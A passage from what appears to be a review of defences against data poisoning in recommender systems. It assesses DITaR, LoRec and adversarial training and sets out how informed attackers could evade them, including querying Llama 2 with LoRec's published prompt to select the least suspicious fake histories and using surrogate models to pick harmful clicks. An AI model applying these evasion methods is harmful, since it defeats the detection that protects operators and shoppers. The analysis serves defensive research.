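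DITaR also saves less time than the comparison of 5 epochs with 100 or more suggests, because the epoch count leaves out training its two-part detector, running the language model over the catalogue and estimating the influence of each flagged purchase. Qin and colleagues give no running times. A shop that already retrains every night would gain at most a day from a faster repair.

DITaR also needs data that is hard to get during a poisoning attack: clean data for the validation set and the small corrective steps, and enough known fakes to set the detector's threshold. Its detector looks for a false interaction among real ones. In an injected account every interaction is false, so there may be no real pattern for the target item to disrupt. If another detector identified the accounts, the operator could apply DITaR's repair step to their interactions, but this use is untested.

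The test for harm is a worse obstacle because it measures whether an interaction makes predictions less accurate, not whether it promotes a target. DDSP put its target into hundreds of recommendation lists with little loss of accuracy, so DITaR might classify many of DDSP's fake interactions as harmless and leave the promotion in place. Qin and colleagues do not report target exposure, so their results cannot rule this out. An operator who already suspects a product could instead measure each interaction's influence on that product's score.

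### Attackers who know the defence

Of the three defences, only adversarial training was tested against an attacker with inside knowledge. Yue and colleagues give the attacker the model's weights and test the attack on models trained with the defence. But the attacker uses the same procedure as before, choosing each substitute with one rough gradient step. An attacker with the weights could do better by trying every possible replacement for each item. An average history in the Beauty dataset has nine items and the catalogue has 12,101, so there are only about 109,000 single-item replacements to try, and fewer that meet the similarity limit.

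The attacks tested on LoRec were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about LoRec could write many candidate histories, give them to Llama 2 with LoRec's published question, and keep the least suspicious. If one in ten passed, the attacker would need ten times as much computation but no more accounts. The attacker could not see the operator's estimates, but a copy of LoRec trained on a surrogate might approximate them. The operator could respond by adding DDSP sequences to the labelled fakes.

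Lower weights would still force an attacker to use more fake accounts. If LoRec reduced each fake user's weight to 0.1, an attacker might need about 2,240 accounts on the Beauty dataset to match the effect of DDSP's 224, and that many accounts would be easier to detect by other means.

DITaR's tests do not include an informed attacker either. Such an attacker could evade the defence by using DITaR's own formula on a surrogate model to estimate each click's influence, then choosing clicks that promote the target without reducing accuracy.

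By late 2026, no one seems to have published a test of these defences against DDSP or the attacks that followed it. Zhao and colleagues tested DDSP without any defence, and Zhang and colleagues, who designed AlignPoison, treated a systematic study of defences as out of scope. Mao and colleagues leave open whether robust training can stop small attacks that use a trigger item, but they point out that IndirectAD's fake profiles may become conspicuous if the trigger and target always appear together. An informed attacker could pair them in only some profiles, but this would weaken the link between the two items.
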